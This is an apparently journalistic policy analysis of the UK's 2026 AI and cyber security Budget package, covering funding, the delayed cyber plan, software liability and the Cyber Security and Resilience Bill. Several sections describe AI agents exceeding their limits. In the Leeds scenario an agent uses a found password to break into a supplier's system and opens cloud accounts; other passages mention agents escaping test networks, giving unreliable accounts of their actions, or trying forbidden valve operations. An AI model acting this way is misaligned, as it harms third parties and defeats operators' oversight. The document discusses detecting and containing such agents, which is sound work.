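The money was new in October, so it is too early to expect results. The Treasury did not say when the tools would come into use, and the government does not appear to have published opening dates for the NERV Centre or the Manchester centre by early December. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026), part of its annual review, describes the Shield as a programme to build agentic detection, analysis and response. In *UK's £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, Galbraith (2026) argued in late November that both programmes' success depends on execution as well as technology. The Cabinet Office promised on 12 October to extend the pilots in which departments scanned their own code. This may bring the quickest gains, because those teams already have working methods.

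The National Cyber Action Plan, which should explain how these programmes fit together, is late. According to Martin, it began as a national cyber strategy due by the end of 2025. Officials renamed it and had almost finished it in July 2026, when Keir Starmer's resignation led to another postponement. They then aimed for mid-November and later for 9 December. The plan was still unpublished on 5 December, and the government gave no reason for the latest delay.

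The delayed plan is separate from the Government Cyber Action Plan of 6 January 2026, which has a similar name but covers government departments and the wider public sector. The UK government says the January plan has more than £210 million in funding and that a new Government Cyber Unit will lead it. The delayed plan is about defending the rest of the economy, where the NERV Centre will face its hardest task.

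Martin expected the plan to have three pillars, called Threat, Growth and Resilience, and to draw on a lecture that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, gave in June. Horne divided cyberspace into near, mid and far spaces. Organisations defend themselves in the near space, and the state acts against attackers in the far space. The mid space consists of shared cloud, technology and telecommunications systems, most of them privately owned. Horne wants the government to work with the companies that run these systems to strengthen them.

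The mid space offers the best chance of easing the repair problem. When a hosting company updates its servers, it protects thousands of customers who may never have heard of the flaw. One such update can achieve more than thousands of warning emails, so it would make sense for the NERV Centre to notify hosting companies first.

The government is otherwise relying on persuasion for now. It regards a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge as central to the plan. Businesses that sign it promise to discuss cyber security at board level and manage risks from their suppliers. Compulsory duties under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill are not expected to be enforced until 2028. In November a House of Lords committee said the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including cyber attacks by Russia, China and Iran. One of its members, Baroness Northover, called the continued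 absence of a plan serious. That criticism is fair, since a company setting its 2027 security budget still doesn't know what the government will ask of it. But most of the technical work on the Shield can continue without the document.

### Weaknesses that a software scan does not find

Even if every owner repaired every flaw on the list, some threats would remain that a scanner cannot detect, such as an employee who has taken a bribe. RUSI, the defence think tank, published a commentary arguing that if attackers and defenders have comparable tools for finding vulnerabilities, the advantage will shift to areas such as insider threats.

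Another example is cryptography, the mathematics used to keep messages secret and to prove that a software update comes from its maker. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had told the American government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

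The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that the NCSC, after a briefing from the United States, also saw none. The NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. As long as the methods stay secret, an attacker would have to discover them independently. Two companies have already done so separately, so a third could too.

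An ordinary vulnerability is a mistake in a particular program, which the program's maker can correct. A weakness in an algorithm affects every program that uses it, even those written without mistakes. A scanner would report no problem on a server that used the algorithm if all its software were up to date.

The repair is also different, because the owner has to replace the algorithm and the computers at both ends of a connection must support the new one. Replacements already exist in the newer American post-quantum standards, which mathematicians developed to withstand future quantum computers and which these weaknesses do not affect. DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) included a call to action on post-quantum cryptography in September, before anyone announced these findings. The NCSC's guidance of March 2025 gave organisations until 2035 to complete the change, while Anthropic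 and OpenAI now plan to finish theirs in the first half of 2027.

The NERV Centre could help with the first stage. A server reveals which cryptographic methods it accepts when another computer connects to it, so a national scan could list the servers that still depend on older methods. The scan would not find older methods inside private networks, backups or the chips of equipment such as smart meters, some of which engineers would have to replace by hand. A new algorithm also cannot protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored. If the old encryption is broken in five years, whoever holds those copies will be able to read them.

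## The Budget of 28 October: what it added and how Healey presented it

The Budget added £64 million to the package of 24 October, along with a promise to consult on who should pay when insecure software lets an attacker in. Most of the new money goes to a National Agentic Security Unit, which will deal with AI agents that escape their operators' control. The additions bring the published total to £685 million, a little short of the "more than £700 million" reported in the press. It is still unclear how much of this is additional public spending and how much is moved from existing budgets.

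### New spending on the day

Koopman reported that the National Agentic Security Unit will receive £40 million to develop ways of monitoring "rogue" AI agents and responding to incidents. The unit covers AI systems that operate outside their intended controls, such as an agent that breaks out of a test network or uses a password without authorisation. It does not seem to cover an agent that follows a criminal's instructions, although the victim would at first see no difference.

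The other £24 million is for cyber security in public services, including hospitals, schools and local authorities. England alone has about 24,000 schools, so an equal split would give each about £1,000 and leave nothing for hospitals or councils. According to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament, the Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026, with more than £210 million, was meant to replace a model in which organisations act alone. The £24 million would go further if it bought shared services, such as monitoring or backups for many schools.

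Hospitals, councils and schools will no longer be allowed to pay criminals who lock their data, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). They will soon have more need of backups, because they will have to restore their own systems. The same press release promised £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses with cyber security, almost four times the Budget's sum for public services.

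### Who pays for a cyber breach

The third addition costs almost nothing now but could eventually matter more than the other two. The government will consult in 2027 on "how to tackle insecure technology at source" and on who should be liable for breaches. The promise takes up one bullet point in a 166-page document, according to Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*. It is still the first formal commitment by a British government to examine the question.

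At present, the customer usually bears the loss when insecure software is attacked. A hospital may lose weeks of work, while the company that sold it the software loses little. The 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has argued that companies know how to build secure products but lack the commercial incentive to do so.

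Ministers could change that incentive through civil liability or statutory duties. Under civil liability, the victim sues after a breach and has to show that a defect in the product caused the loss. Statutory duties would let a regulator fine a company for an insecure product before anyone attacks it. Martin reported that the government had not said which it preferred, when the consultation would begin or which department would lead it. Ministers could extend the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, which has imposed basic security requirements on makers of consumer smart devices since 2024. The European Union has gone further. Its rules allow fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, and their main obligations apply from December 2027.

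The consultation will build on a review by the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales. The commission proposes to treat software and AI systems as "products" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and is taking comments until 14 January. The proposal would help consumers more than businesses, because the Act covers injury and damage to private property. Jaguar Land Rover could not use the Act to recover the cost of a stopped production line unless Parliament also widened the kinds of loss it covers.

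Legislators would also have to decide how careful a software company has to be. Almost all software contains flaws, so a company that had to pay for every breach might charge much more or leave the British market. American proposals stalled for years over this question, and the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, argues that liability would stifle innovation.

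### What the agentic unit would do in an incident

Suppose a haulage company in Leeds asks an agent to find cheaper warehouse space. Without being asked, the agent finds a password in a public file, uses it to enter a hospital supplier's booking system, and then opens accounts on two cloud services so that it can search faster.

The supplier sees a burst of log-ins at night and will probably suspect a criminal. The cloud services see two new customers, and the model's developer may have a record of the agent's work. To detect the agent, the unit would have to get reports from all of them quickly and recognise that they describe one event. It could not easily watch the agent directly, because most agents run on private companies' computers.

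Attributing an ordinary attack means identifying the criminals or state responsible. Here the unit would need to know which model the agent uses, who runs it and whether it departed from its instructions. It could follow the supplier's logs to a cloud account, then to the haulage company and then to the developer's records. If the agent ran on an open-weight model, the developer would probably have no such records. The findings would affect the response, because a break-in ordered by a manager would be a matter for the police.

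To contain the agent, the developer can cancel its access to the model, the cloud services can close its accounts and the supplier can change its passwords. They have to act at almost the same time, since an agent that loses one account may continue from another. An agent that tries a new system every ten seconds will try 360 in an hour and 2,880 in an eight-hour night. Someone also has to copy the logs before the accounts close. Ministers do not appear to have announced any legal power for the unit to order these steps, and many of the companies involved will be American.

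To recover, the supplier has to find and reverse whatever the agent changed. This may be easier than after a human break-in, because the operator or developer may have a list of every command the agent ran. The agent's own explanations are less reliable, as AISI found after its incident in July. The unit could then warn other companies that use the same kind of agent.

Spread over three years, the £40 million comes to £13.3 million a year, which would pay for about 22 technical experts at AISI's current spending per expert. Keeping one desk staffed day and night takes five or six people. The unit will therefore be small and have to rely on other bodies for much of the work.

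### How its remit divides from AISI's and the NCSC's

The government had started planning for such incidents before the Budget. On 12 October the Cabinet Office said that responding to incidents involving agents would require "new expertise and capabilities", and the £40 million looks like the first money for them. It also said that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might be strengthened to cover loss of control, where autonomous systems evade human oversight. A duty to report such cases would help the unit, because a company whose agent has broken into someone else's system has good reasons not to disclose it. The bill's duties are not expected to apply until 2028, so the unit will probably have to rely on voluntary reports at first.

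Three other public bodies could claim responsibility for the Leeds case. One is the Government Cyber Unit, set up to coordinate risk management and incident response across departments (Markson, 2026, *New cross-government cyber unit announced*). The government does not appear to have published a division of labour, so the last column of the table is only a guess at a sensible one.

| Body | Main job | Possible part in the Leeds case |
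|---|---|---|
| AISI | Tests models and researches their risks | Reproduces the behaviour in a closed test and informs the developer |
| NCSC | Helps organisations to resist and respond to attacks | Helps the supplier to secure its systems |
| Government Cyber Unit | Coordinates the response across departments | Steps in if the agent reaches a government system |
| National Agentic Security Unit | Detects and responds to agents outside their controls | Traces the agent and gets its operator and developer to stop it |

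There is a good argument for keeping the new unit separate from AISI. AISI's own test caused the July incident, and an institute should not investigate itself. AISI also depends on developers' goodwill for early access to their models, and developers might be slower to give that access if AISI would also investigate them after an accident.

The argument for separating the new unit from the NCSC is weaker. The NCSC already handles serious incidents and has contacts in the organisations that agents are likely to enter. A hospital under attack will not know whether the intruder is a criminal or a stray agent, so it needs one number to call. The simplest arrangement would be for the NCSC to take all reports and pass those involving agents to the new unit.

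### From £621 million to more than £700 million

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Items with a separate sum on 24 October | £621m |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m |
| Cyber security in public services | £24m |
| Total | £685m |

The press total is at least £15 million higher, most likely because Koopman or the Treasury counted the £10 million a year for research on AI and jobs separately from the AI Economics Institute's £23 million. Three years of that research funding would bring the total to £715 million. But it probably overlaps with the institute's money, in which case £685 million is the better figure.

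Counting the AI companies' £200 million of model credits could also take the total past £700 million. The security items, the two additions and the new money for the Sovereign AI Fund come to £539 million, and the credits would raise that to £739 million, though this figure would mix public spending with gifts in kind.

Martin put the Budget's new funding for cyber defence at £154 million, which equals the sum of £70 million for the NERV Centre, £60 million for the National Cyber Shield and £24 million for public services. The total therefore excludes the £40 million for the agentic unit. In December the Cabinet Office listed the AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence in Manchester as part of the same £154 million, although the other three items already account for all of it. Either the Manchester centre shares one of their budgets, or its money comes from somewhere else and the Cabinet Office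 described the package imprecisely.

### How much is new money

A Budget measure can be new without adding to public spending. The Treasury may raise a department's spending limit, which adds to the total unless it cuts something else. It may instead pay from the reserve it keeps for unplanned needs, or tell the department to fund the measure from its existing settlement, which takes money from an older programme.

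The official wording doesn't make clear which of these applies. HM Treasury called the £120 million for AISI "additional", but the money could be additional to AISI's budget and still come from elsewhere in the Cabinet Office. The Treasury's assurance that the Budget is fully funded would hold in either case. The safest reading is that the package adds at most £685 million to public spending.

The recipients are also only partly clear. The Cabinet Office is responsible for AISI. Martin placed both the NERV Centre and the Cyber Shield at the NCSC. The NCSC's parent body, GCHQ, gets its money from the Single Intelligence Account, the shared budget of the intelligence agencies, and the government publishes few details of how they spend it. If the £130 million for the two programmes goes through that account, the public may find it hard to trace. Hospitals, schools and councils answer to different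 departments, and each will probably want a share of the £24 million.

Most of the items have no published year-by-year profile. An even spread over the four financial years to 2029/30 would give about £171 million a year, but actual spending will probably start lower because the lab, the NERV Centre and the agentic unit have to hire people first. In his *Budget 2026 speech* (2026), Healey said the next Spending Review would be in 2027, so the new bodies will have to ask for longer-term funding when they have few results to show.

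Healey had little room for large commitments. War in the Middle East had raised energy prices and government borrowing costs. The Treasury's Budget document estimated that debt interest would average £14 billion a year more than forecast in the spring, though Healey's speech gave £14 billion as the increase "this year". His main fiscal rule requires tax receipts to cover day-to-day spending. He met it with £15 billion to spare in 2029/30 and £22 billion the following year, after using some of the earlier margin to absorb the higher interest. He refused broad tax rises but doubled a surcharge on banks' profits for 15 months to pay for help with energy bills. The AI package would cost £171 million a year, equal to about 1.2 per cent of the extra debt interest.

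### A "distinctively British approach"

In a statement on 24 October, Healey promised a "distinctively British approach to AI" that would not leave workers behind, would defend the national interest and spread the benefits across the country. Most governments would say the same of their plans, and the British approach is more distinctive in preferring expert public bodies to a general AI law. The AI Biosecurity Lab, AISI, the NERV Centre, the agentic unit, the AI Economics Institute and the chip academy together receive £371 million, or 54 per cent of the £685 million. This preference follows from the speech of 12 October, in which Narayan said the government would not "look to law alone".

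The promise to workers has much less funding. Narayan had pledged that the government would "never leave working people to bear the cost of this change". The first sum in the Treasury's press release was the £10 million a year for research on jobs, although it is one of the smallest. The AI Economics Institute's £23 million is 3.4 per cent of the package, or about 23p a year for each person in work. Some of the £30 million for regional partnerships will also pay for AI skills training.

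Research is a reasonable first step, because nobody yet knows which jobs AI will replace or how quickly, and a large retraining scheme could prepare people for the wrong work. But research does not provide an income to people who lose their jobs. Until ministers say what they will do if the institute finds heavy job losses, the pledge to workers is mostly a statement of intent.

The Treasury also argued that the economic opportunities of AI "will only be realised if" infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. It said better security would give investors confidence and encourage organisations to adopt AI. The first of these arguments is strong for cyber security. Cyber attacks cost British organisations almost £15 billion a year, according to the Cabinet Office, so the £154 million would roughly pay for itself if it reduced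 those losses by 1 per cent for a single year.

The word "only" overstates the case, since businesses have been adopting AI while attacks continue. The Treasury cited estimates by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over the next decade. Output per hour would then be about 4 to 14 per cent higher after ten years. The size of the gain probably depends more on how quickly firms learn to use AI than on whether they fear an attack. Biosecurity fits the growth argument least well, because its main benefit is fewer deaths in a rare disaster. That benefit justifies the spending even if it has no effect on growth.

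Koopman reported that Healey argued on Budget day that the state was more obviously needed in AI than in any other field. His argument is most convincing for the security spending. A company that detected a new virus early could not charge everyone who avoided infection as a result, so private firms will do too little of this work. The same applies to warning strangers about flaws in their servers. The case is less clear for the Sovereign AI Fund, because private investors also buy shares in promising AI companies.

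The Budget offered less on rules, where its main measure was a consultation the following year. Tarek Nseir, co-founder of the company Valliance, told Koopman that the focus on safety was welcome but that businesses needed clearer guidance.

AI was also a small part of the Budget. The three summary points at the top of the Treasury's main Budget press release covered living costs, investment and fiscal discipline, and did not mention AI. Social and affordable housing received a further £1.5 billion, more than twice the AI package. A £100 energy payment for up to 20 million households in England will cost as much as £2 billion.

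### Different accounts of the same spending

| Account | Headline sum | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| HM Treasury, 24 October | "Hundreds of millions" | Opportunity, British firms and security |
| Black Country Radio, 24 October | £600m | Defending the public against AI |
| EconoTimes, 24 October | £415m of £621m | Security programmes |
| Stan, 26 October | £130m of more than £600m | Cyber defence |
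| Koopman, 28 October | More than £700m | AI safety and British technology firms |
| Martin, 28 October | £154m | Cyber defence and software liability |
| Cabinet Office, 3 December | £154m | Cyber defence and ransomware |

The Treasury, which is responsible for growth as well as public money, opened with the opportunities of AI and with British firms. But its itemised list began with security, which gets most of the money. The Cabinet Office concentrated on threats and public protection. Each department stressed its own responsibilities, and neither account is false.

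Koopman's headline described a £700 million bet "to boost British tech firms", but the two Sovereign AI schemes, the Cyber Shield's challenge fund and the AI prize come to £160 million, less than a quarter of the total. The Budget's two additions raised the security share from 67 to 70 per cent. Stan introduced the £130 million for cyber defence with Narayan's remark that Britain cannot rely entirely on technology built overseas, but Narayan was talking about science, chips and AI companies. The Treasury reserved only £25 million of the cyber money, the challenge fund, for British firms.

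By December the Cabinet Office was citing the £154 million to support its ban on ransom payments. It mentioned the Cyber Shield and the Manchester centre, which will take years to build up, but not the £24 million for the hospitals, schools and councils that the ban will affect.

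## Disputes over foreign dependence, regulation and scale

The package's main critics complained that it leaves Britain dependent on American models, that ministers should legislate as well as spend, or that the sums are too small. They did not object to spending public money on AI security. The complaint about dependence has the best evidence, because American restrictions had cut Britain off from some new models only months earlier.

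### British technology and American models

Narayan said Britain cannot rely "entirely" on technology built overseas. HM Treasury went further in the same press release, promising that support for British firms would "make sure the UK isn't reliant on technologies developed elsewhere".

The two Sovereign AI schemes, the chip academy and the Cyber Shield's challenge fund come to £163 million, but no item in the package pays for a general model that could replace Claude or GPT-6. Smith (2026) points out in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that Britain has no developer of its own for such models. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Alphabet owns it. The Treasury presented the credits from OpenAI and Anthropic as a "vote of confidence" in Britain, although using them will tie another public programme to American suppliers.

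A month earlier, technology executives had urged Burnham to commit over £20 billion to sovereign AI infrastructure, meaning infrastructure under British control (Koopman, 2026, *'Resilience or reliance'*). In an open letter, they argued that Britain otherwise risks losing resilience and influence (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). The sum is about 32 times the October package. Borrowing £20 billion at 5 per cent would cost the government £1 billion a year in interest.

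UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 AI businesses, repeated the demand for a national strategy two days before the Budget. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, warned that Britain could become a "vassal state", dependent on the countries that control AI infrastructure. Flagg welcomed the Sovereign AI Fund and the government's plans for AI and hardware, but complained that "nothing joins them together" (Koopman, 2026, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*).

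UKAI cited a recent Google Cloud outage, which it said had affected banks, businesses and courts. The outage is good evidence that relying on a few suppliers is dangerous, but weaker evidence that foreign ownership is, since a British cloud company with the same customers could also break down. UKAI's members would also probably receive some of the money.

The complaint about strategy has some support. In June, Starmer announced a sovereign compute strategy alongside £1.1 billion for the chip industry, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). Experts quoted in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* saw the £1.1 billion plan as a move from abstract policy towards practical control. But about a week after the announcement, MPs voted 255 to 77 against requiring the government to publish a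 Digital Sovereignty Strategy. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the strategy would have had to explain how ministers would deal with foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology, including by supporting domestic alternatives.

Burnham's government has since added the £100 million competition for start-ups and the October measures. It has responded to the executives with a growing set of investments, most of them small compared with the £1.1 billion. It has not produced the single plan that UKAI wants.

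### The American restrictions of summer 2026

Britain had passed no AI law that might have provoked the American export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, or the block on testing bodies abroad. British users had to wait because the United States, a close ally, decided who could use the technology.

The executives' plan for £20 billion of data centres would have let British organisations keep working during a cut-off, but with somewhat older AI. The data centres could have run open-weight models, which are several months behind the frontier, but not Claude Mythos 5, because Anthropic holds the only authorised copies. They would probably also have been full of American chips, which Washington can restrict as well. To have the newest AI, Britain would need to train a frontier model itself and replace it every few months.

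The October package would have helped even less, because an investment in a robotics company or a newly trained chip designer takes years to produce anything. A much cheaper precaution would be to give the Cyber Shield and the AI Biosecurity Lab tools that can switch to an open-weight model, but the government does not appear to have required this.

Such a fallback is difficult because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and testers may struggle to rule out a hidden weakness from their training. A Chinese company cannot switch off a model that runs on a British computer, or read what people type into it if the computer is properly isolated. For reporting on a water company's log-ins, an older model that Britain controls is probably still more useful than having no model.

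This episode supports Narayan's modest version of the argument. Britain should not rely entirely on foreign AI, but it will rely on it heavily while other countries make the best models, and neither £163 million nor £20 billion of data centres would change that soon.

### EU rules and access to American models

Ben Spencer, the opposition's shadow AI minister, worries that aligning British rules with the European Union's could also limit access to US technology. Black Country Radio quoted him asking how the package fits with Burnham's drive for such alignment. He wanted ministers to rule out any alignment that "restricts access to vital US technology for our defence and cyber security".

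The concern is reasonable because EU law places duties on developers of general AI models, and a company that finds those duties burdensome can launch in Europe late or not at all. If Britain adopted the same duties, it could face the same delays. In a case like the PHP flaws, where attacks began on the day of disclosure, defenders without the latest model would be at a disadvantage.

Smith cites figures from the research organisation GovAI showing that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. If alignment raised Britain's rate to the EU's, about four more releases in every 100 would arrive late or never. That would be a real disadvantage, but most models would still arrive on time. The percentages also count every release equally, although one delayed model for cyber defence could matter more than several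 minor ones.

Smith blames "regulatory friction" for the delays. Britain has no general AI law, so such a law cannot explain the British figure, although data protection and other laws may contribute to it. Ministers do not appear to have answered Spencer directly. Spencer's question also omits the summer's restrictions, which came from Washington and would not have been prevented by ruling out EU alignment.

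### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government is pursuing new AI rules mainly through a bill it designed for ordinary cyber security. The bill updates 2018 regulations on essential services, such as energy, water and health care, and some digital services. It extends them to data centres, companies that run other organisations' IT, and suppliers that essential services depend on. As introduced, it requires an initial report of a serious incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours.

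The Bill has moved slowly, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025).

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | Introduced in the Commons |
| 6 January 2026 | Commons second reading, the first main debate |
| February 2026 | Commons committee |
| 16 June 2026 | Commons report stage and third reading |
| 14 July 2026 | Lords second reading |
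| 1 and 3 September 2026 | Lords committee |

According to Smith, the Lords report stage, usually the last chance for major changes, was due on 26 October. The Commons must agree to anything the Lords add, so the Bill probably had not received its final approvals by early December.

The AI provisions came late in this process. On 4 September, the day after the Lords committee finished, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. The government had also expanded the information that providers must consider when deciding whether to report an incident. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office said it would work with parliamentarians, technical experts and the affected operators to develop its plans for AI incidents, near misses and loss of control.

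A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent a repeat. Smith describes much broader powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make developers run tests and punish those that refuse. Both accounts could be right, because an investigator who cannot examine a foreign company's model will often fail to find the cause of an incident. The amendment's effect will depend more on how ministers use the powers than on their stated purpose.

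Suppose a power company schedules repairs with an AI agent built on an open-weight model. On Smith's reading, the Bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier. A large American company with British customers would have reason to cooperate with an order under the Bill, but a foreign developer that gave the model away and has no office in Britain could probably ignore it.

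It is hard to define which near misses companies should have to report. If an agent at a water company tries to open a valve it has no permission to touch, and a separate lock stops it, no one is harmed. Twenty reports of such attempts from companies using the same model could reveal a dangerous fault before one succeeds. But if 500 companies each had an agent that took 1,000 actions a day, and locks blocked 1 per cent of them, a duty to report every blocked action would mean companies filing 5,000 reports a day. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that a reporting duty will depend on which organisations it covers, what counts as "frontier" and how the law defines an incident.

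Smith's complaint about scrutiny is fair. MPs had finished their detailed work on the Bill in June, and two Lords committees that examine constitutional questions and ministers' powers had reported by 21 July, three months before the amendment. Telecompaper reported that secondary legislation and consultation with industry will follow. Consultation helps, but Parliament usually cannot amend secondary legislation, only accept or reject it. Both also take time, so AI developers almost certainly had no duty to report a near miss under the Bill in December 2026.

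### Whether spending can stand in for law

In early October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address. Spending was easier to agree on because a new centre does not require companies to do anything.

Supporters of binding rules can argue that the developer or operator is usually the first to learn that an AI system has failed, and both have commercial reasons to stay quiet. OpenAI did disclose the Hugging Face incident, but the public can't rely on every company to do the same. AISI's access to new models also depends on companies' goodwill, which could weaken if a competitor gained an advantage by skipping tests. A larger budget for AISI does not oblige companies to disclose failures or submit models for testing.

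Some members of the House of Lords also want emergency powers, including an "AI kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems, and Richard Wainwright of the security company Okta wants one to be considered for the Bill. A British order could stop British organisations from using a model, and perhaps British data centres from running it, but it could not shut the model down in an American data centre or recall downloaded copies. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported the objection that British firms also need to reduce their reliance on foreign technology. A shutdown could harm a hospital that depends on the model, so an emergency power would be safe to use only if essential services could manage without it.

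Others want AI development itself to slow down. Their best argument is that this would give Britain's defences time to catch up. The new high-security laboratories are years from completion and the Cyber Shield may take until 2031, while frontier models improve every few months. Extra money cannot speed up all of this work. Black Country Radio reported that leaders in the United States and China, where most AI companies are based, have shown little interest in limiting the pace. Britain could not slow development alone, because the companies would continue elsewhere.

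The AI verification work that the Cabinet Office promised to support could make an international agreement to limit AI easier to enforce. Countries would sign such an agreement only if they could check that the others were keeping to it, and this work could supply those checks. It may be the most useful item in the October plans for people who want a slowdown, though the government did not present it that way.

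In a submission to the Commons committee, which UK Parliament published, contributors "motivated by the severe risks of future AI systems" supported both measures to control AI development and measures to increase resilience once systems are in use. They also warned that autonomous systems fail in unintuitive ways that people can easily miss, which is a reason to collect reports of near misses.

The case for building expertise first is that a government without it writes bad rules. Officials who have never investigated an agent that escaped its limits will struggle to define a near miss, and may choose a definition of "frontier" that is out of date before it takes effect. Narayan's example of the factory inspectors also illustrates that a law achieves little if nobody can enforce it. Baker adds that heavy-handed rules could make Britain less competitive, though she works for a company that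 sells security tools to the businesses concerned.

Not all business groups see safety rules as an obstacle to growth. Jordan Cummins, a director at the employers' organisation CBI, argued that firms will adopt AI faster if they are confident that it is safe, secure and good for their workforce. Clear rules could provide that confidence as well as spending can. In *Autumn Budget 2026* (Callegari, 2026), Nik Kairinos, chief executive of RAIDS AI, welcomed the money but said that governance had not kept pace with the spread of AI. He wanted guidelines on recording what an AI system does, comparing its behaviour with what is normal, and keeping people in charge of autonomous agents.

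The case for acting now is strongest for a duty to report serious incidents. It would place little burden on companies, would not delay launches and would give the new public bodies information they need. Requiring British approval before a model's release is harder to justify. If an American company refused to apply, ministers would have to waive the rule or keep the model away from British cyber defenders. The case for inspection powers is weaker than for incident reporting but stronger than for pre-release approval, and their value depends on whether AISI and the cyber agencies have enough skilled people to use them.

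### Is £415 million a lot?

Comparing the security items with a yearly budget requires assuming how long the money will last. The table spreads each sum over three years, the most likely period for AISI's money. Over four years, each yearly figure would be a quarter lower.

| Part of the package | Per year | Compared with | Per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, £120m | £40m | AISI's existing budget | £60m | 67% |
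| Biosecurity initiative, £165m | £55m | Government biosecurity spending, as stated in the 2023 strategy | About £1.5bn | 4% |
| Cyber Shield and NERV Centre, £130m | £43m | Government spending on cyber security and old IT, 2022 to 2025 | About £870m | 5% |
| All security items, £415m | £138m | Alphabet's capital spending, 2025 | About £68bn | 0.2% |

The package makes a large difference to AISI but a small one to biosecurity and cyber defence as a whole. The older cyber programme, worth £2.6 billion over three years, also paid to replace outdated systems, which the NERV Centre can find but not repair. The £1.83 billion for the National Biosecurity Centres is a poor comparison for the £165 million because it pays for buildings that should last for decades.

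AISI will probably have about £100 million a year, more than ten times the starting annual budget of either the Canadian or the American institute. Canada launched its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or roughly £5.5 million a year, and Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million (about £7.4 million) for 2024. The comparison is limited because these were starting budgets and the institutes do not all pay for the same things. AISI funds outside research, for example, while the American institute can draw on other parts of a much larger government. The American restrictions also affected AISI despite its larger budget.

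Almost any public programme can look tiny beside an AI company's spending. Alphabet spends the equivalent of the whole £415 million in a little over two days, but mostly on data centres and equipment that earn money from customers. Spending on safety research would be a fairer comparison, but companies do not publish it in a consistent form. A more useful comparison is Basecamp Research, a single specialised company that raised $140 million (about £104 million) in September, slightly more than the AI Biosecurity Lab's entire public grant. The lab will have to compete for scientists with many companies of that size.

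The spending also looks small next to losses from cyber attacks. According to SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament* (2025), the official figure of almost £15 billion a year is based on an average cost of more than £190,000 per significant attack, which implies about 77,000 such attacks a year. But no budget could prevent all of them, so the total does not show how much the government should spend. The average is also a poor guide to the rare attacks that do the most damage, such as the one on Jaguar Land Rover, which cost the equivalent of about 13 per cent of the yearly total.

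For those, a better guide is the Office for Budget Responsibility's estimate that an attack on critical national infrastructure could temporarily add more than £30 billion to government borrowing. If the Cyber Shield and the NERV Centre together reduced the chance of one such attack by half a percentage point, they would save an expected £150 million of borrowing, slightly more than they cost.
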